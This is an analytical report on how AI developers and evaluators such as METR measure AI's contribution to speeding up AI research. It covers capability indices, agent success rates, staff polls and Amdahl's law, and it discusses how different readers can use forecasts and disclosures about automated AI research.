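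Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the problem. In the example, both tokenizers give 0.39 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this unit when he published a score for Microsoft's model MAI-2 Base. OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test set, and the two companies use the same tokenizer, so Microsoft's score of 0.819 can be compared directly with OpenAI's. It puts the model close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case. Other developers would need a test set that everyone can use and nobody has trained on. That is difficult to arrange because a text stops being a fair test once it gets into the training data.

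The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits, so a few unusual files can shift the average. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible. He also questions how much the lower log-perplexity contributed to the mathematical results. They arrived together, but nearly everything about OpenAI's models was improving at the same time, so reaching 0.76 may have mattered less than Pachocki believes. One episode in mathematics can't settle this. Seeing whether a second developer's model gets similar results when it reaches 0.76 on the same test would be much better evidence.

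The chart also falls steeply in 2026. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to the automation of research, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

### Agent workdays, finished tasks and lines of code

OpenAI tries to measure AI's contribution more directly by tracking what its agents do. *Research acceleration*, its September 2026 post, reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This doesn't necessarily mean a fourfold speed-up, even though adding the person's own day gives 4.1 days of work where there used to be one.

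But agent-workdays measure how much people use the agents. The sum is valid only if an agent's day is worth as much as a researcher's. Somebody also still has to check the agent's work. People also use cheap labour for less valuable jobs. A researcher with idle agents may ask for ten versions of an analysis when one would do.

Even excellent agents can only speed up the parts of a project that they work on. Imagine a research project that takes ten days: four to write code, four to wait for a training run, and two to decide what the results mean. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, it takes half a day and the project takes six and a half. That is a speed-up of 10/6.5, or about 1.5. If the coding took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only 1.7. In general, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then:

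overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is the quickest way to check a dramatic productivity claim. It leaves out one benefit: a researcher can run several projects in parallel while agents do the coding, though this only helps if there are enough chips for all the experiments.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Doubling the success rate doesn't double the speed of research. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes explaining a three-hour task to an agent and checking the result, then does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. At a 23% success rate, the task takes the researcher 159 minutes on average instead of 180. At 46%,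 it takes 117 minutes. If such tasks fill 30% of the working week, the researcher's overall speed-up rises from about 4% to about 12%.

The numbers in that example are invented, and a more skilful user would do better. But the error generally runs in the same direction, because a success rate can double while most of a researcher's week stays the same.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to hand to the agents. As agents improve, researchers will probably give them harder work, which holds the rate down. The rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents, if researchers learn which tasks the agents handle well and stop delegating the rest. Giving each new model the same set of tasks would avoid both effects, but the tasks would soon become too easy. The average also combines very different results, such as 79% success for monitoring training runs and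 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so how much a team benefits depends heavily on the work it does.

Anthropic has published similar numbers. According to Tom's Hardware, it reported that Claude's success rate on its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much faster each new model can make some training code run. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The speedup depends on how slow the original code was, and engineers have already spent years optimising the code for Anthropic's real training runs, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely. The test is better evidence that models are improving at optimising code than of how much faster Anthropic can train a model.

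Lines of code are a worse measure. Anthropic's engineers were each producing about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. AI can write long programs with little effort, including ones nobody needed, and a good engineer sometimes improves a system by deleting code.

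### The slope of a capability index

At Anthropic, METR first looked at how fast the models were improving, then asked how much of that improvement was due to AI. This avoids having to guess how much a line of code or a day of an agent's work contributes.

Comparing models released over several years requires one measure of ability that covers them all. Individual benchmarks can't cover that span, because early models fail every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. A capability index combines many benchmarks into a single scale by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has its own version, which METR calls AECI.

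METR's researchers plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two.

The METR staff combined this with much more evidence from inside Anthropic, a good deal of which the company redacted. Besides the training records and staff surveys, Mowshowitz lists data on the efficiency of algorithms, headcount and spending on agents, and about 15 interviews with staff. From all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

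METR's judgement has a wider range than the statistical estimate, even though METR had more evidence for it. The statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 mostly reflects how the scores scatter around the two lines, assuming that AECI is a good measure and that October 2025 is the right place to divide the data. The judgement's range of 1.3 to 3 also allows for those assumptions being wrong. When a forecast depends on the real pace of progress, the wider range is the one to use.

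#### How the method changes the answer

METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated depend heavily on its assumptions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that they range from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9 (almost three years of progress in one), according to how METR analysed the benchmarks. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included.

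One reason for the spread is that a capability index has no natural unit, so nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 155 represents as much improvement as the step from 100 to 105. If the same improvement adds more points higher on the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration.

The measured speedup also depends on the date chosen for the break. Suppose an index rises by one point a month for 21 months and then by nine points in the next three. If you divide the data at month 21, the slope goes from 1 to 3 points a month, so the rate of progress triples. If you divide it at month 18, the slope goes from 1 to 2, so the rate only doubles. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability with Mythos Preview, describes a real case in which the ratio of the slopes was 1.86 or 4.28 depending on the breakpoint.

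The period before the break matters just as much. METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like a speed-up. Part of the baseline also comes from before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, looked for acceleration across the industry in four measures of capability. Two separate lines fit three of the measures best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch found no acceleration in the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. If Anthropic had already sped up when it adopted reasoning, a baseline that averages the periods before and after that change will make its later progress look more exceptional than it was.

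The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and a single line through a whole year of data would understate the latest pace. AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. But AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and reinforcement learning works best on those, so progress on messier work may well be slower.

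METR was most confident in its conclusion about computing power. A company that suddenly starts to train much larger models will see its scores jump without any help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model, so that the jump might be temporary, but found no reliable estimates of the compute behind recent models. METR had Anthropic's own records and concluded that training compute was growing no faster than before. Compute is still a large source of progress, but faster growth in compute was not the reason the line became steeper.

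#### What progress would look like without the extra AI help

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This does not mean that AI does 80% of the research, which would be a far larger contribution.

To work out what AI's 80% share of the acceleration implies, you have to assume how the causes combine. The simplest assumption is that they add up. If Anthropic is progressing at 2 times its old pace, the acceleration is the extra 1. AI supplies 80% of that, or 0.8, and everything else supplies 0.2. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI multiplies its pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

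| Overall pace, compared with the baseline | Pace without the additional AI help | Multiplier from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

If the causes multiply instead, AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. At a pace of 2, its multiplier is then 2 to the power of 0.8, which is also about 1.7. The result therefore depends much less on how the causes combine than on the 80% figure, which METR considers very uncertain, according to Infobae. With a true share of 50%, the multiplier would be about 1.3 if the causes add and 1.4 if they multiply. Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude during the baseline period, so "without the additional AI help" doesn't mean without AI.

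The 80% also describes only October 2026, not the whole year since October 2025. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. If AI is now the main cause and is still improving, progress could accelerate further, which matters to anyone extending the line. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

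*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling, and no measurement described here is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### Why a 12-fold gain in productivity is weak evidence

The most striking number in METR's assessment came from informal Slack polls, in which employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

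METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered quickly and with little thought, and the question is difficult even for someone who spends an hour on it. Respondents have to imagine doing this week's work without AI, even though they would probably have chosen different work if they hadn't had it. An engineer who uses AI to build a tool in an afternoon may truthfully say it would have taken two weeks by hand, but nobody would have built it without AI.

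In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The company was using that survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research, so these problems don't always push the result upwards. METR's earlier research had found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

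It helps to spell out what such a claim would literally mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* does this for an earlier and smaller number. A literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. The author, who works at an AI safety research group, considered this very unlikely, but said that believing it would radically shorten his forecast timelines.

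The 12-fold estimate could be honest and roughly correct for the tasks people had in mind, and still be consistent with METR's much lower figure for the company. If AI makes 44% of the work 12 times as fast and does nothing for the other 56%, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.56 + 0.44/12), or about 1.7, the multiplier calculated above. With a sixfold gain on the same 44%, it would be about 1.6. So the productivity that staff report could double in a few months while the company's progress hardly changed, because most of the remaining time goes into things like waiting for experiments.

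Repeated polls can still be useful if the questions and the people stay the same. A sharp rise is a sign that the way staff work has changed, and a good reason to look at the other measures. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was more cautious than the employees polled. According to Chan and Huamani, he said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

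### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Critics quickly cited the figure, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes it in a list of Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company's conduct.

Leading a piece of work is a matter of degree, so reasonable people could disagree about who led if a researcher suggests a direction in one sentence, Claude runs the experiments for two days, and the researcher then rejects half the results. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to decide who led. This lets it classify far more work than human raters could, and apply the same standard every month if it keeps using the same model. But the rating model may share Claude's blind spots or give Claude too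 much credit. The best safeguard would be to have human researchers rate a sample of the same work without seeing the model's answers, and to publish the rate of agreement alongside the 26%.

It also matters whether the share is of tasks or of effort. A quarter of all tasks could be a small part of the total effort if Claude mostly leads short ones. If the share is of effort, and the work Claude leads takes people no time at all, staff would still have to do 74% of the work, which would make research at most 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. That is well below the multiplier of 1.7 that follows from METR's estimates. The two figures are compatible because staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting people with work that people still lead. The share that Claude leads is therefore a poor measure of the speed-up so far. It is more relevant to when the company might no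 longer need people for most of its research.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. If the share of the work Claude leads started at 1% in February 2026 and keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the odds (the share that has changed divided by the share that hasn't) grow by a constant factor in each period. The odds grew about 35-fold as the share rose from 1% to 26%. If they did so again in the next six months, Claude would be leading 92% of the work by February 2027.

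Neither calculation is a good forecast. They start from the same figures, but their results for February 2027 differ by 41 percentage points, and the last tasks to move from people to AI will probably be the hardest. Monthly measurements would narrow the range considerably, because the S-shaped curve and the straight line diverge within a few months.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind also reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had continued to rise at a steady rate. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company concluded that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power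 and organisational investment.

On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, appeared to take a different view. He told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Like Sergey Brin, he may have meant ordinary help with research, or he may have been describing progress since the October report. But both statements could be true even of the same period. Suppose an index has been rising by 12 points a year. Researchers have used up the easiest ideas, so without AI it would rise by only 8 points this year, and help from AI adds the other 4. AI is then a major factor, responsible for a third of all progress, but the index still rises by 12 points and the line on the chart stays as straight as before.

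A steady trend is therefore good evidence of how fast progress is going, but poor evidence of how much AI contributes to it. The same limitation applies to the calculation from METR's 80%, which implied that Anthropic would have sped up slightly even without the extra help. Diminishing returns were one reason METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If Anthropic's other sources of progress were diminishing, AI would be contributing more than a multiplier of 1.7 suggests.

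Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon deserves some caution. When one model lands above the line, a developer can nearly always find something unusual about it, and a single point is too little evidence to tell a lucky model from a new trend. Anyone who looked at Anthropic's released models after Mythos Preview had the same problem. If the next two Gemini models are also above the old line, and the compute behind them has not grown unusually fast, Google DeepMind will need a different explanation. It could let outsiders run that test by publishing the index scores with their dates, even if it kept the benchmarks secret.

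### A checklist

It is worth asking the following before using any of these numbers in a forecast.

| Check | What to ask | What to do if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Faster than in which period, and who chose where it ends? | If the data points are public, move the break three months in each direction and recalculate. Otherwise don't rely on the exact ratio. |
| Denominator | Is this a share of tasks, hours, lines of code or total progress? | Don't convert it into a speed-up in research. |
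| Grader | Did staff, outsiders or the developer's own model decide what counted as success? | Give little weight to the level, and some to the change over time if the grader stayed the same. |
| Models included | Does the number cover unreleased models, or models from other developers? | Assume that the developer has at least one model newer than those in the data. |
| Interval | How wide is the range, and does it allow for a flawed measure as well as for noise? | Use a range at least as wide as METR's 1.3 to 3, since METR had far better access than most readers will. |

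## What different readers can do with a disclosure

Even a figure that passes all these checks is useful only to someone who can still change a decision because of it. A share trader can act within minutes, but a university that wants to redesign a degree may need years, so they need developers to disclose different things.

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what a developer could disclose about a large training run before it begins. The list builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to assess risks before and during training, to be open with the public about how they did so, and to give more sensitive details to trusted bodies such as their home governments. Belfield's list includes the run's expected start and end dates, its computing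 power, the kinds of training data, and the location and security of the computers. It also includes how capable the developer expects the model to be, whether the model might approach a risk threshold, how staff will watch for surprises during training, and which testers will have access to the model and for how many weeks.

Outsiders could check some of these items against each other. Suppose a developer expects to use 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in 90 days on 100,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster can do only about 3 × 10²⁶ in that time, a tenth of the stated figure. A regulator could ask the company to explain the gap, which may be due to a second cluster.

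Belfield thinks disclosure would take little extra work, since a company needs most of this information to plan the run anyway. Secrecy is the harder problem. Belfield suggests telling the public whether the company's security is good enough and telling only the government how it works. For dates, computing power and expected abilities, Belfield mostly concludes that someone must weigh the benefit to society against the company's commercial interests. Belfield's list centres on one big training run. Much progress now comes from training after that run, so a developer following the list today should also disclose when its own staff will start using the model.

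### Matching the disclosure to the decision

It is easier to weigh those interests with a particular reader in mind. The lead times below are rough estimates.

| Reader | A decision | Notice needed | What would change it | Usable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Whether to restrict automated AI research | 1–3 years | How much research AI does without people, and how fast that is rising | Raw series, with a probability for each year |
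| Regulators and government testers | How many specialists to hire, and for which risks | 6–12 months | When training ends and which thresholds the model may reach | Range of dates, in confidence if necessary |
| Cyber defenders | When to replace vulnerable systems | 1 year to several | The chance that attackers will have a given ability | Probability for each half-year |
| Job centres | Which retraining to pay for | 1–2 years | Which tasks AI will finish without help | Range of dates for named tasks |
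| Employers | How many trainees to hire | 6–12 months | Success rate and cost for each kind of task | Raw series by task |
| Unions | What to demand in a multi-year agreement | Until the next negotiation | Forecasts for the tasks their members do | Range of dates |
| Schools and universities | Which courses to expand or close | 2–5 years | Which skills will still be scarce when students graduate | Plain statement with a range of dates |
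| Investors | What to pay for shares | Minutes to weeks | Spending commitments, delays, thresholds crossed | Dated figures that everyone gets at once |
| Insurers | What to cover, and at what price | Up to a year, until policies renew | The chance of a dangerous new ability within the policy year | Probability for each period |
| Safety researchers | Which tests to build | 3–12 months | Expected abilities, and when testers will get access | Range of dates, with raw scores |
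| Independent forecasters | Whether to revise a forecast | None | Past scores, including those of unreleased models | Raw series |
| General public | What to learn, and how to vote | Months to years | What AI will probably do, and by when | Plain statement with a date and a chance |

Lawmakers need a lot of notice, because even a year's warning of a new capability may not give Congress enough time to pass a law. In June 2026, two members of the US House released a draft bill that would make frontier developers hire licensed auditors. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the draft's safety provisions but doubted that it would pass, partly because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections.

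Lawmakers also lack some of the figures they would most want. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research AI has automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much new models depend on ideas from AI. OpenAI has since published a little about the last of these. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

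Even when forecasts are vague, lawmakers can justify steps that would do little harm if the forecasts are wrong. Fist and Khan call these low-regret actions in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues require each proposal to have little downside, or to bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. Making companies slow their research would have a far greater downside, so a lawmaker should want a probability and a date before voting for it.

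Most hospitals and small firms can't do much with a table of probabilities, and need a national cyber agency to turn it into an instruction. In early December 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. An IT manager can act on that without a view about AI. The agency needs the probabilities to decide when to issue such an instruction.

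Employers should look at cost as well as ability. In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, described in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents for three months. That alone is a weak reason for another employer to hire fewer people, because the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 220 working days, that is about $530,000, more than most employers pay any engineer.

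An insurer has to consider that one AI model could harm many clients in the same week. If 100 clients each have a 5% chance of a loss, the expected number of losses is five whether or not the risks are linked. But if all 100 would suffer the loss together, the insurer needs enough money to pay 100 claims at once.

Safety researchers need to hear about a model before it is finished, especially if they want to run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who don't. Belfield notes that these studies give better evidence than automated tests but can cost more and take longer. A tester with ten working days, as METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, would struggle to run one.

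Most people see little of the progress that these disclosures describe. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* pointed out in December 2025 that the year's advances were most noticeable in coding agents, which most people never use, and warned that people can't prepare for a pace they can't appreciate. One forecast, from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives an event, a date and a probability that a newspaper reader could understand without help. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, he sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement. Readers would still have to work out what that means for their jobs.

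### An agency that needs 12 months to prepare

A hypothetical tax authority needs 12 months to replace its old login system. In January 2027, it worries that criminals will soon have AI models that can break into the old system without expert help. Postponing the replacement by six months would save $2 million, but every six months that the old system stays in use while criminals have such a model would cost $10 million.

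If a developer says only that it expects "significant progress soon", an authority can't tell whether that means this spring or 2030, so it has to rely on its own guess.

A median date is better. But if the developer gives November 2028 and the authority starts 12 months earlier, in November 2027, there is a 50% chance that the new system will come too late. The authority also can't work out from the median alone whether it would be worth paying to start now.

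It can do so with a probability for each half-year. Here are two possible forecasts, both with a median in November 2028:

| When criminals get the ability | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | 5% | 0% |
| July–December 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| January–June 2028 | 20% | 8% |
| July–December 2028 | 20% | 53% |
| 2029 | 25% | 27% |
| Later or never | 20% | 10% |

If the authority starts now, the new system will be ready in January 2028. If it waits six months, it will also be exposed for the first half of 2028. Under Forecast A, there is a 35% chance that criminals will have the ability by the end of that period. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 35% of $10 million, or $3.5 million, and saves only $2 million. The authority should start now. (If an ability that arrives partway through a half-year does only half the damage, the expected cost is $2.5 million and the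 choice is the same.)

Under Forecast B the chance is only 10%, so waiting costs $1 million on average and saves $2 million. The authority should wait until July. It should start then if the forecast hasn't changed, because the next six months of delay would cost $6.3 million on average.

The two forecasts have the same median but lead to opposite decisions in January. Under Forecast A, there is a 15% chance that criminals get the ability before 2028, too soon for the authority to have the new system ready, compared with 2% under Forecast B. The 15% chance might justify paying for extra staff to check suspicious logins this year as temporary protection.

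A forecaster who doesn't want to publish a full table could give only the dates by which the chance of an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives these dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's 50% date was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. Both gave January 2027 as the 10% date, so their forecasts were the same for an agency that must act on a 10% risk.

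### How the same autumn's disclosures led to opposite conclusions

Forecasters are the best-documented users of what developers publish. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. One method in their August update used Anthropic's staff surveys to estimate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The surveys, adjusted for one unusually strong model, implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027.

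In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and the biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. They all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

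The group's model simulates many possible futures. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% of these futures had AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. METR's figures imply a factor of about 1.7, so the group kept only the simulated futures that matched it. Half of those reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave later dates, between July 2027 and mid-2028.

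A result that a model considered so unlikely could mean that the model was wrong, that METR's estimate was wrong, or that something improbable really happened. The group thinks its model was wrong and has started to look for the reason. But consider someone who trusted the 4%. Suppose METR had a 70% chance of reporting such a figure if it was true, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is true, given the report, is:

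(0.04 × 0.7) / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 13%

If METR had only a 2% chance of reporting the figure in error, the answer would be 59%. So how much to update depends heavily on how likely METR was to be wrong. Outsiders can't judge this well because of Anthropic's redactions.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also used the published version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra compared it with the wording of Anthropic's threshold for AI research and concluded on 6 November that the company had already crossed that threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it might cross it soon.

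Cotra also estimated how much AI must be helping the researchers. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If the pace of progress has doubled without faster growth in computing power, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour must rise with the square of the speed-up, which means a four- to nine-fold increase. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because the easiest discoveries are made first. That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the estimate depends on the doubling being real and mostly due to AI.

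#### Naam's case that forecasts run ahead of reality

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both disclosed how often their agents finish real research tasks of various lengths. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, used the data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take. His estimates were about nine minutes for Google's agents and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after an allowance for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

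A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that task length doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to iXBT, Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 14 points a year. At that rate, five doublings would take less than two years, so the gap alone would make the forecasts about two years early. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing, because the 80% task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

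The task length also depends on the success rate required, which here is 80%. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and at 35% of those that take four to eight, so at a 50% standard the task length would be roughly two hours instead of 16 minutes. An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a success rate of 80% or more, while a researcher who checks every result can save time with 50%.

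Much of the disagreement between METR and Naam comes from their having measured different things. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving while people led most of the research. Naam looked at what agents at two other companies could finish without people. Agents that often fail can still speed up research, so Naam's figures don't refute METR's. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has to manage without anyone checking its work, and Naam's data are more direct evidence of whether agents can do that. They are a good reason to doubt a date as early as February 2027.

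The companies may also differ. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate for the best models since late 2024, a much smaller increase than the near-doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

The readings also differ on what caused Anthropic's acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions a similar objection from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but outsiders can't check most of its evidence.

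Some further data would help to decide between the two readings:

| Data | Would support a date in 2027 | Would support Naam |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's success rates by task length, month by month | The 80% mark is already hours and rising quickly | It is minutes and rising slowly |
| Each new model's success on one fixed set of real research tasks | Large gains, which harder assignments had partly hidden | Small gains, because staff had learned which tasks to delegate |
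| Anthropic's quarterly spending on training, experiments and staff | Capabilities rose faster than spending can explain | Spending explains most of the rise |
| A trial that withholds AI from randomly chosen projects | Those projects take far longer | They take only a little longer |

The trial would be the most convincing, because people judge their own speed badly. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Those tools are long out of date. A newer METR study, which Lifland and colleagues cite, found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and METR thought this was an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A company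 could avoid that problem by deciding itself which projects could use AI, if it was willing to let some of them fall behind.

Until such data exist, a plan has to work whichever reading is correct. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warns against both plans that assume there is more time and plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

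### Whether officials, firms or workers have acted

It is much harder to show that anyone outside the forecasting world has changed a plan because of a developer's forecast. The clearest public examples are of people citing forecasts. Vice President JD Vance referred to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la*. This shows that the scenario had reached the White House, but not that it affected any decision. Also, independent forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, not a developer.

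AI staff have acted on what they know, though mainly by asking others to act. Fist and Khan describe an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers called on the government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. The December advice on cryptography went further by telling organisations to replace their systems, but it responded to advances that had already happened. Better evidence would be a budget, hiring plan or union agreement that cites a developer's forecast and changes because of it.

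Officials have some reason not to tie a plan to one date. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was back to November 2027. A ministry that had rewritten its plans after each change would have reversed itself within a year.

### How readers misuse disclosures

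In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, used the company's targets to explain to policymakers what was coming. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* said that OpenAI envisioned hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years. Altman had presented both dates as goals that OpenAI might miss, and the hundreds of thousands in his announcement were GPUs, not interns. Ball asked readers to assume that the laboratories were serious about their goals. They probably were, but a company can be serious about a goal that it expects to miss. Ball's advice depended less on the dates, and *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* called the uncertainty itself the most important fact for policymakers.

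Readers can also mistake a measurement for a forecast of something else. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that many people took METR's chart of task lengths as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. METR's study offered little information about AGI, and a trend in software tasks can't show when AI will be able to do most other jobs.

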